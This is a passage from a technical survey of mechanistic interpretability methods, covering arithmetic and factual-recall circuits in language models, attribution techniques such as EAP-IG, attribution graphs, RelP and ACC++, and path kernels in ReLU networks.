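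Within the blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of them follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 is most active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. Each neuron whose rule fits "226 − 68 =" slightly raises the logit of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

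A rule was assigned to a neuron if the overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron and the prompts the rule should cover exceeded 0.6. This classified 91% of the important neurons, some of them under several rules.

To test the rules, they set all the neurons of one type to zero. Accuracy on prompts that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on other prompts. They also worked out which rules applied to each prompt, using only its numbers, and removed the neurons with those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with rules that didn't apply.

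The selective damage is good evidence that the rules matter. The number of rules is less certain, because people devised the categories and chose the threshold. Accuracy also doesn't show whether two rules contribute separately or replace each other. An experimenter could test this by removing two types from the same prompt, first one at a time and then together, and measuring the logit of the right answer.

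Some of the rules can't be fully independent. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers and often write information for later layers instead of promoting an answer. Removing one of these neurons could weaken a later rule that depends on it.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found similar rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and traced how one leads to another. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how features influenced one another on a single prompt. On "36+59=", two paths run side by side:

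| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Look up the pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Neither path alone determines the sum. Of the nearby numbers ending in 5 (85, 95 and 105), 95 is the closest to 92. The paths combine late, and almost no feature represents the full sum until the last layers.

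The clearest intervention used a different text, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active there, because volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998. Only the last digit changed, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. The last-digit path therefore passes the second test in one direction. To test the other direction, one would shift the rough size and check that the answer still ends in 5.

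A feature can also feed two computations that support different answers. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to write "9". They also activate features that use the 9 as an intermediate result, and these lead to the correct answer, 27. Removing the features for 4 + 5 would affect both computations, even though they compete at the output.

Asking the model is no substitute for such experiments. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. But they found the same two paths in the graph as before.

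### Facts as a sum of votes

To complete "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", a model needs to know both what the prompt is about and what kind of answer it calls for. Chughtai and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, handles the two largely separately. By the time the model reaches the final "of", early MLP blocks have already stored facts about the Colosseum at the end of its name. Four mechanisms then act on the final token:

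- Subject heads attend to the Colosseum and promote facts about it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, including Italy and Spain.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP blocks promote many countries too.

The model answers "Italy" because subject heads and relation heads both promote it, and their contributions add up in the logits. Most of the heads that Chughtai and colleagues single out are in the middle and later layers. For example, head 31 of layer 13 is a relation head for both sports and countries, and head 17 of layer 22 is a subject head that promotes "basketball".

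Chughtai and colleagues give a toy example of how circuits can together produce an answer that none could produce alone. To test whether a number is divisible by 6, a model can use one circuit that adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another that adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias that subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only if the number is divisible by both, so 12 gets 0.5 and 9 gets −0.5. They call a result additive only if the parts promote clearly different sets of answers, so two copies of the same circuit, which would only make the model more confident, don't count.

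Subject heads and relation heads respond to different parts of the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball", even though the answer should be a country. When Chughtai and colleagues used activation patching on the most important relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which suggests that these heads hardly depend on the subject.

How a mixed head is counted depends on the smallest unit of analysis. A head's output is a weighted sum of what it copies from each token, so Chughtai and colleagues could calculate how much of its effect on the model's answer came from the subject and how much from the relation. They labelled a head mixed if neither part was more than ten times the other. If the head is the smallest unit, it belongs to one circuit that uses the whole prompt, but splitting its output by source gives two contributions.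 This split is imperfect because some information about the subject has already reached the relation's tokens before the head copies from them.

The same reasoning applies to the Mary and John sentence, where a model has to predict both that the next word is a name and which name it is. Anything that promotes names in general raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally and cancels out of the logit difference, so the circuit that Wang and colleagues found covers only the choice between the two names.

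Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten, so their account needs support from other models and methods. Some of that support comes from a question that takes two steps to answer.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features for saying a capital. The Texas features and the say-a-capital features together promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues report that the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas. A model might learn such a shortcut by memorising a similar sentence.

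Lindsey and colleagues could easily separate the pathway for the state from the pathway for the kind of answer. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed much the same. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". Since "Dallas" was still in the prompt, any shortcut from it was presumably still promoting "Austin", but too weakly to outweigh the California features.

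Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this kind of analysis and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They built on Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, who had found small sets of MLP neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state. The newer system works in four stages:

1. It keeps the neurons with high enough attribution scores.
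2. For each neuron, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer.
3. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, so that neurons with the same source but opposite effects end up apart.
4. Language models write a description of each group and score how well it predicts the group's behaviour.

The system produced 64 groups for a set of questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, setting most of them to zero one at a time made little difference. The exceptions were informative:

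| Group removed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" has a probability of 96.5% |
| Capital city | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| Dallas and Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| Against southern capitals | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

The result for the capital group fits the additive account of factual recall. When the group's support for capitals is removed, the model gives another fact about Dallas. The last group suppresses the right answer while the others promote it.

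The remaining 52.7% may not all come from the shortcut, because neurons outside the removed group may also represent Texas. The drop is also larger than it looks, since the odds in favour of "Austin" fell from about 28 to 1 to roughly even. A better test would hold all the state features at their values from the Dallas prompt, change the city to Oakland, and measure the logit of "Austin". Any fall in the logit would have to come from a route that bypasses the state. This test would be difficult because it requires finding all the state features.

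The graph could also miss a route. The graphs for Claude take the model's attention patterns as given. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the graphs leave out the computations in the attention layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups, 64, by hand, so it is not a count of the model's mechanisms. With fewer groups, "Dallas" and "capital" might have ended up in the same group. The evidence that the two strands are separate comes from the interventions, in which researchers could change one strand and leave most of the other intact.

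Arora and colleagues also used the system on a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give harmful medical advice. The user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks, in a hurry, about five leftover pills. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. When the researchers removed a group of neurons that responds to "pills" and steers towards safe answers, the rate of harmful advice rose to 88%, although 21% of the answers were then incoherent. Removing a group that responds to "ridiculous" reduced the rate to 12%. Both groups influence the response to the same prompt, and the answer depends on the balance between them.

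Removing a third group reduced harmful answers to zero, but this group seems to support following instructions in general. A large effect on the answer doesn't show that a group is specific to the behaviour under study.

### Heads that take over

In all these cases, the mechanisms leave some trace in an ordinary run of the model. The Backup Name Mover Heads in the Mary and John circuit leave very little, because they do little of the copying unless the Name Mover Heads are removed. The Name Mover Heads are in layers 9 and 10, and most of the eight backups are in layers 10 and 11.

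The backups would therefore get low attribution scores on the intact run, and a participation profile based on those scores might omit them. Such a profile would correctly describe what produced the answer on that run but would mispredict what happens after an intervention.

To measure how much the Name Mover Heads contribute, an experimenter could remove them while holding every other head at its activity from the intact run, so that the backups could not respond. If the logit difference fell by much more than the 5% that Wang and colleagues measured, the difference between the two drops would show how much the rest of the network had compensated in their experiment. The backups would account for only part of that compensation, because the heads that push against the right name also respond.

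The joint-removal test applies here too. If removing the backup heads alone barely lowers performance, but removing them together with the Name Mover Heads lowers it by far more than 5%, the two groups can replace each other.

The Name Mover Heads and their backups may not form two complete circuits. The Name Mover Heads depend on the S-Inhibition Heads, and the backups may too. An experimenter could patch the S-Inhibition Heads so that they point to the other name, once with the Name Mover Heads in place and once without them. If the answer switches to "John" both times, the backups depend on the same earlier steps, and it is more accurate to describe one circuit with a spare copy of its last step.

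## Tracing the circuit of a single input

A trace of the Mary and John prompt may include or omit the Backup Name Mover Heads, depending on how the analyst runs it. Before computing any scores, the analyst has to choose the units to count, the output to explain, the baseline for comparison and the number of units to keep. An analyst who compares inputs should make the same choices for all of them, because a change of settings could otherwise look like a difference between circuits.

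### Choices to make before tracing

Whole attention heads and MLP blocks take the least compute to analyze, because a model has few of them and using them requires no extra training. But the same MLP blocks appear in circuits for very different tasks. Neurons and features give more detail but require computing many more scores, and features also require a trained dictionary.

Some methods also count a unit separately at each token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* treats one neuron at two tokens as two nodes. This separates what the neuron does at the second "John" from what it does at the final "to". But the tenth token of one sentence may have no counterpart in another, so to compare prompts with different wording, the analyst has to match tokens by role (such as "the repeated name") or merge each unit's entries across tokens.

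The analyst can measure the output by the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which isolates the choice between the two names, but many prompts have no obvious wrong answer to subtract. For those, the analyst can use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens moves. Hanna and colleagues note that KL divergence works for any task. However, with this measure, an edge that only shifts probability between "a" and "the" also counts.

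The baseline determines which part of a unit's activity needs explaining. Using a matched corrupted prompt as the baseline excludes whatever the two prompts have in common. The corrupted prompt must align with the original token by token, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that edge attribution patching and its main variants all depend on such a prompt. A good one can be hard to write for a question typed into a chatbot. A baseline of zero avoids this problem, but it attributes importance to units for processing that almost any English sentence would require. Circuits from different prompts should therefore look more alike with a zero baseline.

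The simplest cut-off is a fixed share of the units, such as the top 10%. This makes all circuits the same size and so easy to compare, but a simple prompt's circuit may contain units the prompt hardly needs. The alternative is to enlarge the circuit until it is faithful enough, which fits its size to the prompt but takes extra runs to test each size. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges that kept at least 85% of the model's performance.

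Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of their scores so the circuit can include the heads that make the correct name less likely.

### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids a separate run for every edge. It estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when the input to a component changes slightly. For an edge from component u to component v,

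EAP score = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where z is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and L is the loss, here the logit difference with its sign reversed. The score predicts how much the loss would rise if the edge carried its corrupted value. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The prediction fails if the loss happens to be flat at the clean prompt. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, therefore averages the gradient over a series of blends between the two prompts:

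EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) · Σ over k = 1 … m of ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))/∂(input of v)

Here e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of blends. With m = 1, the formula reduces to plain EAP. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough. The steps for one prompt are:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save every component's output.
2. Blend the embeddings so that they are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradients.
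3. For each edge, multiply the average gradient by the difference between the two saved outputs.
4. Keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.
5. Delete any component left without incoming or outgoing edges, since it can no longer pass on information from the clean prompt.
6. Run the resulting circuit with everything else corrupted and check its faithfulness.

Li and Subramani apply the same scoring to nodes and keep the top K% of them, with K between 1 and 30.

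An invented example shows what the blending adds. Suppose an edge carries the value 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference equals this value up to 2 and stays at 2 for anything higher. Corrupting the edge would raise the loss by 2.

| Share of clean prompt | Value on the edge | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | −1 |
| 40% | 1.6 | −1 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 0 |
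| 80% | 3.2 | 0 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0 |

Plain EAP uses only the last row, so it gives the edge a score of 0. The average gradient over all five rows is −0.4, which gives an EAP-IG score of (0 − 4) × (−0.4) = 1.6. With more blends, the score would approach the true value of 2.

Blending can also help EAP-IG find some substitutes that patching one edge at a time would miss. Suppose two edges each carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference stops rising once their sum reaches 1. Patching either edge alone has no effect, as in the OR gate. But blending weakens both edges together, so their sum is below 1 in the first two rows, and each edge gets a score of 0.4. EAP-IG is less likely to find the Backup Name Mover Heads, which contribute little on an intact run.

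The blends are also necessary when the metric is KL divergence. On the clean prompt, the divergence compares the unpatched model's output with itself, so it is at its minimum, zero. The gradient at that minimum is also zero, so plain EAP would give every edge a score of 0.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits, though circuits based on real patching were sometimes more faithful than either. Real patching is itself an imperfect standard, because it scores each edge separately and misses their combined effects.

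Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from one modified backward pass, which treats factors such as normalisation denominators and attention weights as constants. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the method's scores with real patching on 100 IOI prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for scores based on plain gradients. The comparison didn't include integrated gradients, and Li and Subramani found that RelP and EAP-IG often select different components.

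### Noise in single-prompt traces

Hanna and colleagues averaged their scores over many prompts, which evens out errors. The scores for a per-input circuit are not averaged in this way. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, compared the two kinds of circuit on IOI in GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG and allowing each circuit 1,000 edges. The task circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits traced on single prompts recovered less than 50% on average.

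The problem was worse on harder questions. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to do better than a random choice of edges. Using more blends didn't help. Wu and Barez suspect that the gradients are noisy and that scoring edges separately misses how they combine.

Their remedy, Best-of-N sampling, uses paraphrases:

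1. Write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Compute EAP-IG scores for the original and for each paraphrase.
3. Build ten circuits of the same size, one from each set of scores.
4. Run all ten on the original question and keep the most faithful.

On MMLU, the winning circuits reached an average faithfulness of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total. Circuits traced on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Averaging the ten sets of scores did not help, possibly because it lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording.

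These figures use a modified faithfulness score, because the usual one becomes unstable on single questions. In one example, the model's score was −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit's was 0.10. The usual formula gives a faithfulness of about 2.2. Wu and Barez instead use

1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1)

where the letters mean the same as in the usual formula. The result always lies between 0 and 1, and it penalises a circuit equally for falling short of the model and for exceeding it. In the example it is 0. But the model barely distinguished the original question from the corrupted one, so a low score there says little about the circuit. It is safer to trace prompts on which the corruption makes a clear difference.

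Best-of-N also selects the winner on the same question that it then reports, so a circuit can win partly by luck. Wu and Barez offer some evidence that the winners are better for other reasons. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender stereotype, they removed the gender-related features they had found through the best and worst of the ten circuits. Removing the features from the best circuits reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for those from the worst. The gap remained when they divided the reduction by the number of features.

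The ten circuits for one question can still differ considerably. For a randomly chosen IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared the circuits with one another and with the task circuit, using 500 edges for each. Only 66 edges appeared in all of them, and another 23 appeared in all but the circuit traced on the original prompt.

Comparing inputs with Best-of-N also requires checking which prompt each selected circuit was traced on. In the IOI experiments, the "paraphrases" were nine other prompts chosen at random from the dataset, so an ABBA prompt could receive a circuit traced on a BABA prompt. Choosing only from prompts with the same name order would prevent this.

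### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues used to study the Dallas prompt, need no corrupted prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build them. The method first replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs from features that are seldom active. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

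a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ over layers j ≤ l of W_dec(j→l) · a(j)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) holds the feature activities, and ŷ(l) is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalizes the transcoder for inaccurate outputs and for having many active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also tested how well a transcoder could replace the MLP blocks of a smaller, 18-layer model. The test used prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and the replacement model predicted the same next token on only half of them.

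Half is too low for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and normalisation denominators.
2. Build the replacement model with those values frozen.
3. At every token and layer, add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. Each of these differences becomes an error node in the graph.
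4. Calculate the direct effect of every token embedding, active feature and error node on each later feature and on the output logits.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The effect in step 4 is the source's activity multiplied by the total weight of the direct routes from source to target. Because the attention patterns and denominators are frozen, these effects add up. If a Texas feature receives 3 from Dallas features, 1 from features for "state" and 0.5 from error nodes, its total input is 4.5.

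The corrected model's output matches the original model's exactly, but only because the error nodes add the difference back. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. To test whether they do, researchers have to intervene on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed the Dallas features. The error nodes also have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what caused them.

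Around a hundred features are active at each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers usually group similar features before interpreting it.

Freezing the attention patterns also means that the graph doesn't show what affects where the heads attend. In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", while "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend.

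Cross-layer features also complicate a layer-by-layer profile. It is natural to record a feature at the layer where it reads from the residual stream, but most of its effect may come from what it writes several layers later. Two inputs that share such a feature could then seem to share early processing, even though the feature matters mostly in late layers.

Training the transcoder takes the most resources, but an analyst doesn't always have to train one. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. It uses pretrained transcoders and lets users set features to chosen values to see how the output changes.

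### Tracing the neurons themselves

Arora and colleagues showed that an analyst may not need a transcoder. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons, then compresses the result back to the width of the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of this compressed output. Arora and colleagues instead scored the neurons before compression, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They think this works because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons meaningful units in a way that output coordinates are not.

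One test of the approach used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits built from trained features. RelP eliminated this difference and used one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were then enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it.

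Those 200 neurons form a task circuit, because Arora and colleagues averaged the scores over 300 pairs of prompts. The count doesn't establish how many neurons the model needs for one sentence, or whether it would need the same ones for another.

When no matched prompt is available, the same method can use a baseline of zero. Each neuron's score is then its activity multiplied by its RelP coefficient. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on both "The parents" and "The parent", with a coefficient of 0.5. Its score is 0 with the matched baseline, because its activity doesn't change, and 1.5 with the zero baseline. A neuron that responds equally to plural and singular subjects would therefore enter the circuits for both sentences only with the zero baseline.

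Neuron circuits have no error nodes, and every unit belongs to the original model. But two prompts may share a neuron for unrelated reasons. The scores also treat attention weights as constants, so they leave out a neuron's influence on where a later head attends, even if that is its main effect on the answer.

### Tracing the causes of attention

Franco and colleagues use their method, ACC++, to explain why a head attends to a particular token. ACC++ improves on an earlier method, attention-causal communication (ACC), and needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt.

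How strongly a head attends from token d to token s depends on a score, which it computes by multiplying the two tokens' vectors with a matrix Ω. This matrix combines the head's query and key weights. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, u and v, each with a strength σ:

score(d, s) = Σ over k of (x_d · u_k) · σ_k · (v_k · x_s)

A pair contributes to the score when the attending token's vector, x_d, has a component along u and the other token's vector, x_s, has one along v. Since the residual stream is a sum, the analyst can also split x_d and x_s into the outputs of the earlier components. For head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small, attending from the final "to" to "Mary", the procedure is:

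1. Take every component in the earlier layers, plus the token embedding, and measure how much it writes at "to" along each of the head's u directions. Each pairing of a component with a direction is a candidate signal. There are 118 sources and 64 directions, which makes 7,552 candidates.
2. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the head's attention to "Mary".
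3. Remove the candidates one at a time, starting with the highest score, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges in the circuit.
4. Repeat the search on the other side with the v directions, removing each candidate from every token that the head could attend to.
5. Move to the heads that supplied the signals and explain their attention in the same way.

The trace starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards until no attention remains to be explained.

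A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so tokens compete for attention, and a signal that raises every token's score by the same amount doesn't change the weights. ACC++ accounts for this competition when it ranks the candidates. ACC used a linear approximation instead, which added spurious components to its circuits.

The threshold is k/d, where d is the number of tokens available to attend to and k lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Franco and colleagues chose this range because it separates ordinary attention weights from unusually large ones in the models they studied. The Mary and John prompt has 14 tokens up to the final "to", so with k = 2.5, the value they used for IOI, the threshold is 0.18.

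Stopping at a threshold can leave out signals that have the same effect as those in the circuit. Suppose five signals each add 0.6 to the score for "Mary" and the other 13 tokens each have a score of 0. The attention to "Mary" starts at 0.61 and falls to 0.46, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.12 as the search removes the signals one by one. The search stops after the fourth, so the circuit omits the fifth. On a similar prompt, a tiny change in the ranking could leave out a different signal, and the two circuits would appear to differ.

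Even so, ACC++ produces much smaller graphs than its predecessor. On IOI, the average sizes were:

| Model | Nodes with ACC | Nodes with ACC++ | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

Gemma-2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total. A graph can have more nodes than that because the same head can appear several times, once for each pair of tokens.

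After the reduction, the selected signals still meet the method's own criterion, since removing them brings the attention below the threshold. Because this criterion only concerns attention, Franco and colleagues also tested the model's answer. Removing ACC++ signals changed performance on IOI much more than removing random signals did, although the residual stream stayed almost the same.

Franco and colleagues then tried to label the signals automatically. They gave a language model the contexts in which a signal was strongest, and it generated a short description. A judge model then classified each context in a mixture of strong and random ones as fitting the description or not. They called a signal interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong contexts. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M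 and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is fairly low, since a vague description such as "structural or sequence-completing token" can do better than chance.

ACC++ does not trace what led an MLP block to write a signal, so when a branch of the graph reaches an MLP block, it ends there. This limits the method more on a question about the Colosseum, where early MLP blocks supply the facts, than on IOI, where attention heads perform most of the known computation. Attribution graphs trace through MLP blocks but do not explain why attention heads attend where they do, so the two methods could complement each other on the same prompt.

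The directions come from the model's weights, so they are the same for every prompt. An analyst can therefore compare circuits signal by signal. Franco and colleagues separated ABBA prompts from BABA prompts this way, even when their circuits used the same heads.

### How the method affects measured overlap

Li and Subramani directly measured the gap between components and neurons. The other entries in the last column are inferred from how each method works.

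| Method | Unit | Cost for one input | What it leaves out | Likely effect on measured overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on components | Heads and MLP blocks, or the edges between them | A corrupted prompt and about five forward and backward passes | Activity that is the same on both prompts | Raises it, because each unit does many jobs |
| Best-of-N | Edges between components | Ten EAP-IG traces, plus ten test runs for each circuit size | The same as EAP-IG | Raises it if inputs share paraphrases; lowers it if luck picks the winner |
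| Attribution graphs | Transcoder features | A trained transcoder, then a graph for each prompt | Why heads attend where they do, and what causes the error nodes | Lowers it if one concept is split among several features; raises it if prompts differ mainly in the causes of attention |
| RelP on neurons | MLP neurons | One backward pass, with or without a corrupted prompt | Effects on where heads attend | Lowers it compared with components; a zero baseline raises it again |
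| ACC++ | A component paired with a direction | One forward pass, then a search for each attention weight | What drives the MLP blocks | Lowers it, because a match requires the same component and the same direction |

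## Reading participation from gates, experts and weight components

The methods in that table all estimate how much each unit contributes. In some networks, an analyst can read part of the record of participation directly. A ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input, and a mixture-of-experts model selects particular blocks of weights for each token. For other networks, researchers can train a decomposition that splits the weights into small pieces and predicts which pieces each token needs. But a part can be on without being needed, and how often that happens differs between these kinds of record.

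### Gates in a ReLU network

A ReLU neuron works like a gate that is open when its input is positive and closed otherwise. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) uses this to rewrite a network as a sum over paths. A path starts at one input number, goes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. It is active if all its gates are open.

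An active path contributes its input number multiplied by all the weights along it. If the input number is 2 and the weights are 0.5, 3 and −1, the path adds −3 to the output. If any gate on the path closes, the path adds nothing. The contributions of all the paths add up exactly to the network's output.

The neural path feature of an input x has one entry per path, φ_p(x), which is the path's input number if the path is active and zero if it isn't. The neural path value, v_p, is the product of the weights on the path. Then

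output(x) = Σ over paths p of φ_p(x) · v_p

The neural path kernel compares two inputs by multiplying their path features entry by entry and adding up the results. Only paths that are active for both inputs count. In a fully connected network, the same number of active paths starts from every input number, so the kernel splits into two factors:

K(x, x′) = Σ over paths p of φ_p(x) · φ_p(x′) = (x · x′) × N(x, x′)

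Here x · x′ is the dot product of the two inputs, and N(x, x′) is the number of paths starting at any one input number that are active for both inputs.

Even a small network has too many paths to list, but N is easy to calculate. A shared path has to pass through a neuron that is on for both inputs in every layer. If n₁ such neurons exist in the first hidden layer, the path can go through any of them. It can then continue through any of the n₂ such neurons in the second layer, whichever one it used in the first. For L hidden layers, this gives

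N(x, x′) = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_L

An analyst only has to run each input once, note which neurons are on, and count the matches in each layer.

Suppose a network has four hidden layers of 100 neurons, and each of two inputs turns on 50 neurons in every layer.

| Hidden layer | Neurons on for both inputs | Share of each input's 50 | Share of paths still in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.9 | 90% |
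| 2 | 40 | 0.8 | 72% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 4 | 20 | 0.4 | 17% |

Each input has 50⁴ = 6.25 million active paths per input number, and the two inputs share 1.08 million of these, or 17%. If the gates for the two inputs were independent, the inputs would share about 25 neurons per layer and 6% of their paths, so the actual path overlap is nearly three times as large.

The product doesn't show in which layers the inputs diverge. In layer 4 they share only 20 neurons, fewer than the 25 expected from independent gates, although the product is well above the chance level. If the same four counts came in reverse order, the inputs would start far apart and grow more alike, but the product would still be 17%. The product also shrinks with depth. Two inputs that share 80% of their active neurons in every layer share 41% of their paths in a four-layer network, but only 11% in a ten-layer one. The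 profile should therefore keep the factor for each layer, even if the analyst also reports the product.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh also show that if the gates stay fixed while the weights train, then in very wide layers the kernel K is proportional to how far correcting an error on one input shifts the output on the other. To test how much of a trained network's performance comes from its gates, they took the pattern of gates from one network, held it fixed in a second network of the same shape, and trained only the second network's weights, starting from random values. The second network did as well on new images as an ordinary ReLU network when the gates came from late in training, but worse when they came from early in training.

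This is good evidence that the overall pattern of gates matters, at least for the small image datasets in the experiments. It is weaker evidence about any single gate. Two active paths that contribute +3 and −3 both count towards N, even though their contributions cancel.

### Training gives easy inputs more paths

In *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tracked N, which they call the "overlap kernel", during training. They trained a ReLU network with five layers of 16 neurons on points around a circle. The target value varied slowly along the top half of the circle and quickly along the bottom half.

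The gates were random at the start of training. By the time the loss had fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, points in the top half had many more active paths than points in the bottom half, and this pattern changed little during the rest of training. Most gates had therefore settled well before the network fitted the data closely.

To see how this happens, Yadav and colleagues built a similar network in which a separate linear network controls the gates, so each gate is open on one side of a straight line through the circle and closed on the other. After training, many neurons, especially in the last layer, were open for roughly the top half. When they froze the gates at random settings, the network needed more than 2,000 passes through the data to reach a low loss, instead of about 200.

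They found the same preference in a modified set of clothing photographs. Five classes kept their ordinary labels, and the researchers made the other five harder to learn by splitting them into 25 groups and labelling the groups at random. The images with ordinary labels had more active paths throughout.

Raw counts of shared paths are therefore misleading. Suppose that, in the circle network, each easy input turns on 12 of the 16 neurons in every layer and each hard input turns on 6. Two easy inputs with independent gates would share 9 neurons per layer, and so 9⁵ = 59,049 paths. Two hard inputs with *identical* gates would share only 6⁵ = 7,776. Dividing by each input's total number of paths corrects this, giving 24% for the easy pair and 100% for the hard pair.

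Inputs that share a path need not be close to each other either. Yadav and colleagues give an example of a ReLU network that takes a single number as input, in which one path is active for inputs from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3.5, but not in between.

This kind of reading doesn't work for most language models. Many use smoothed versions of the ReLU, which let small negative values through, so few neurons are exactly off. Attention also multiplies activations together in ways that a sum over fixed paths doesn't describe.

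### Expert paths

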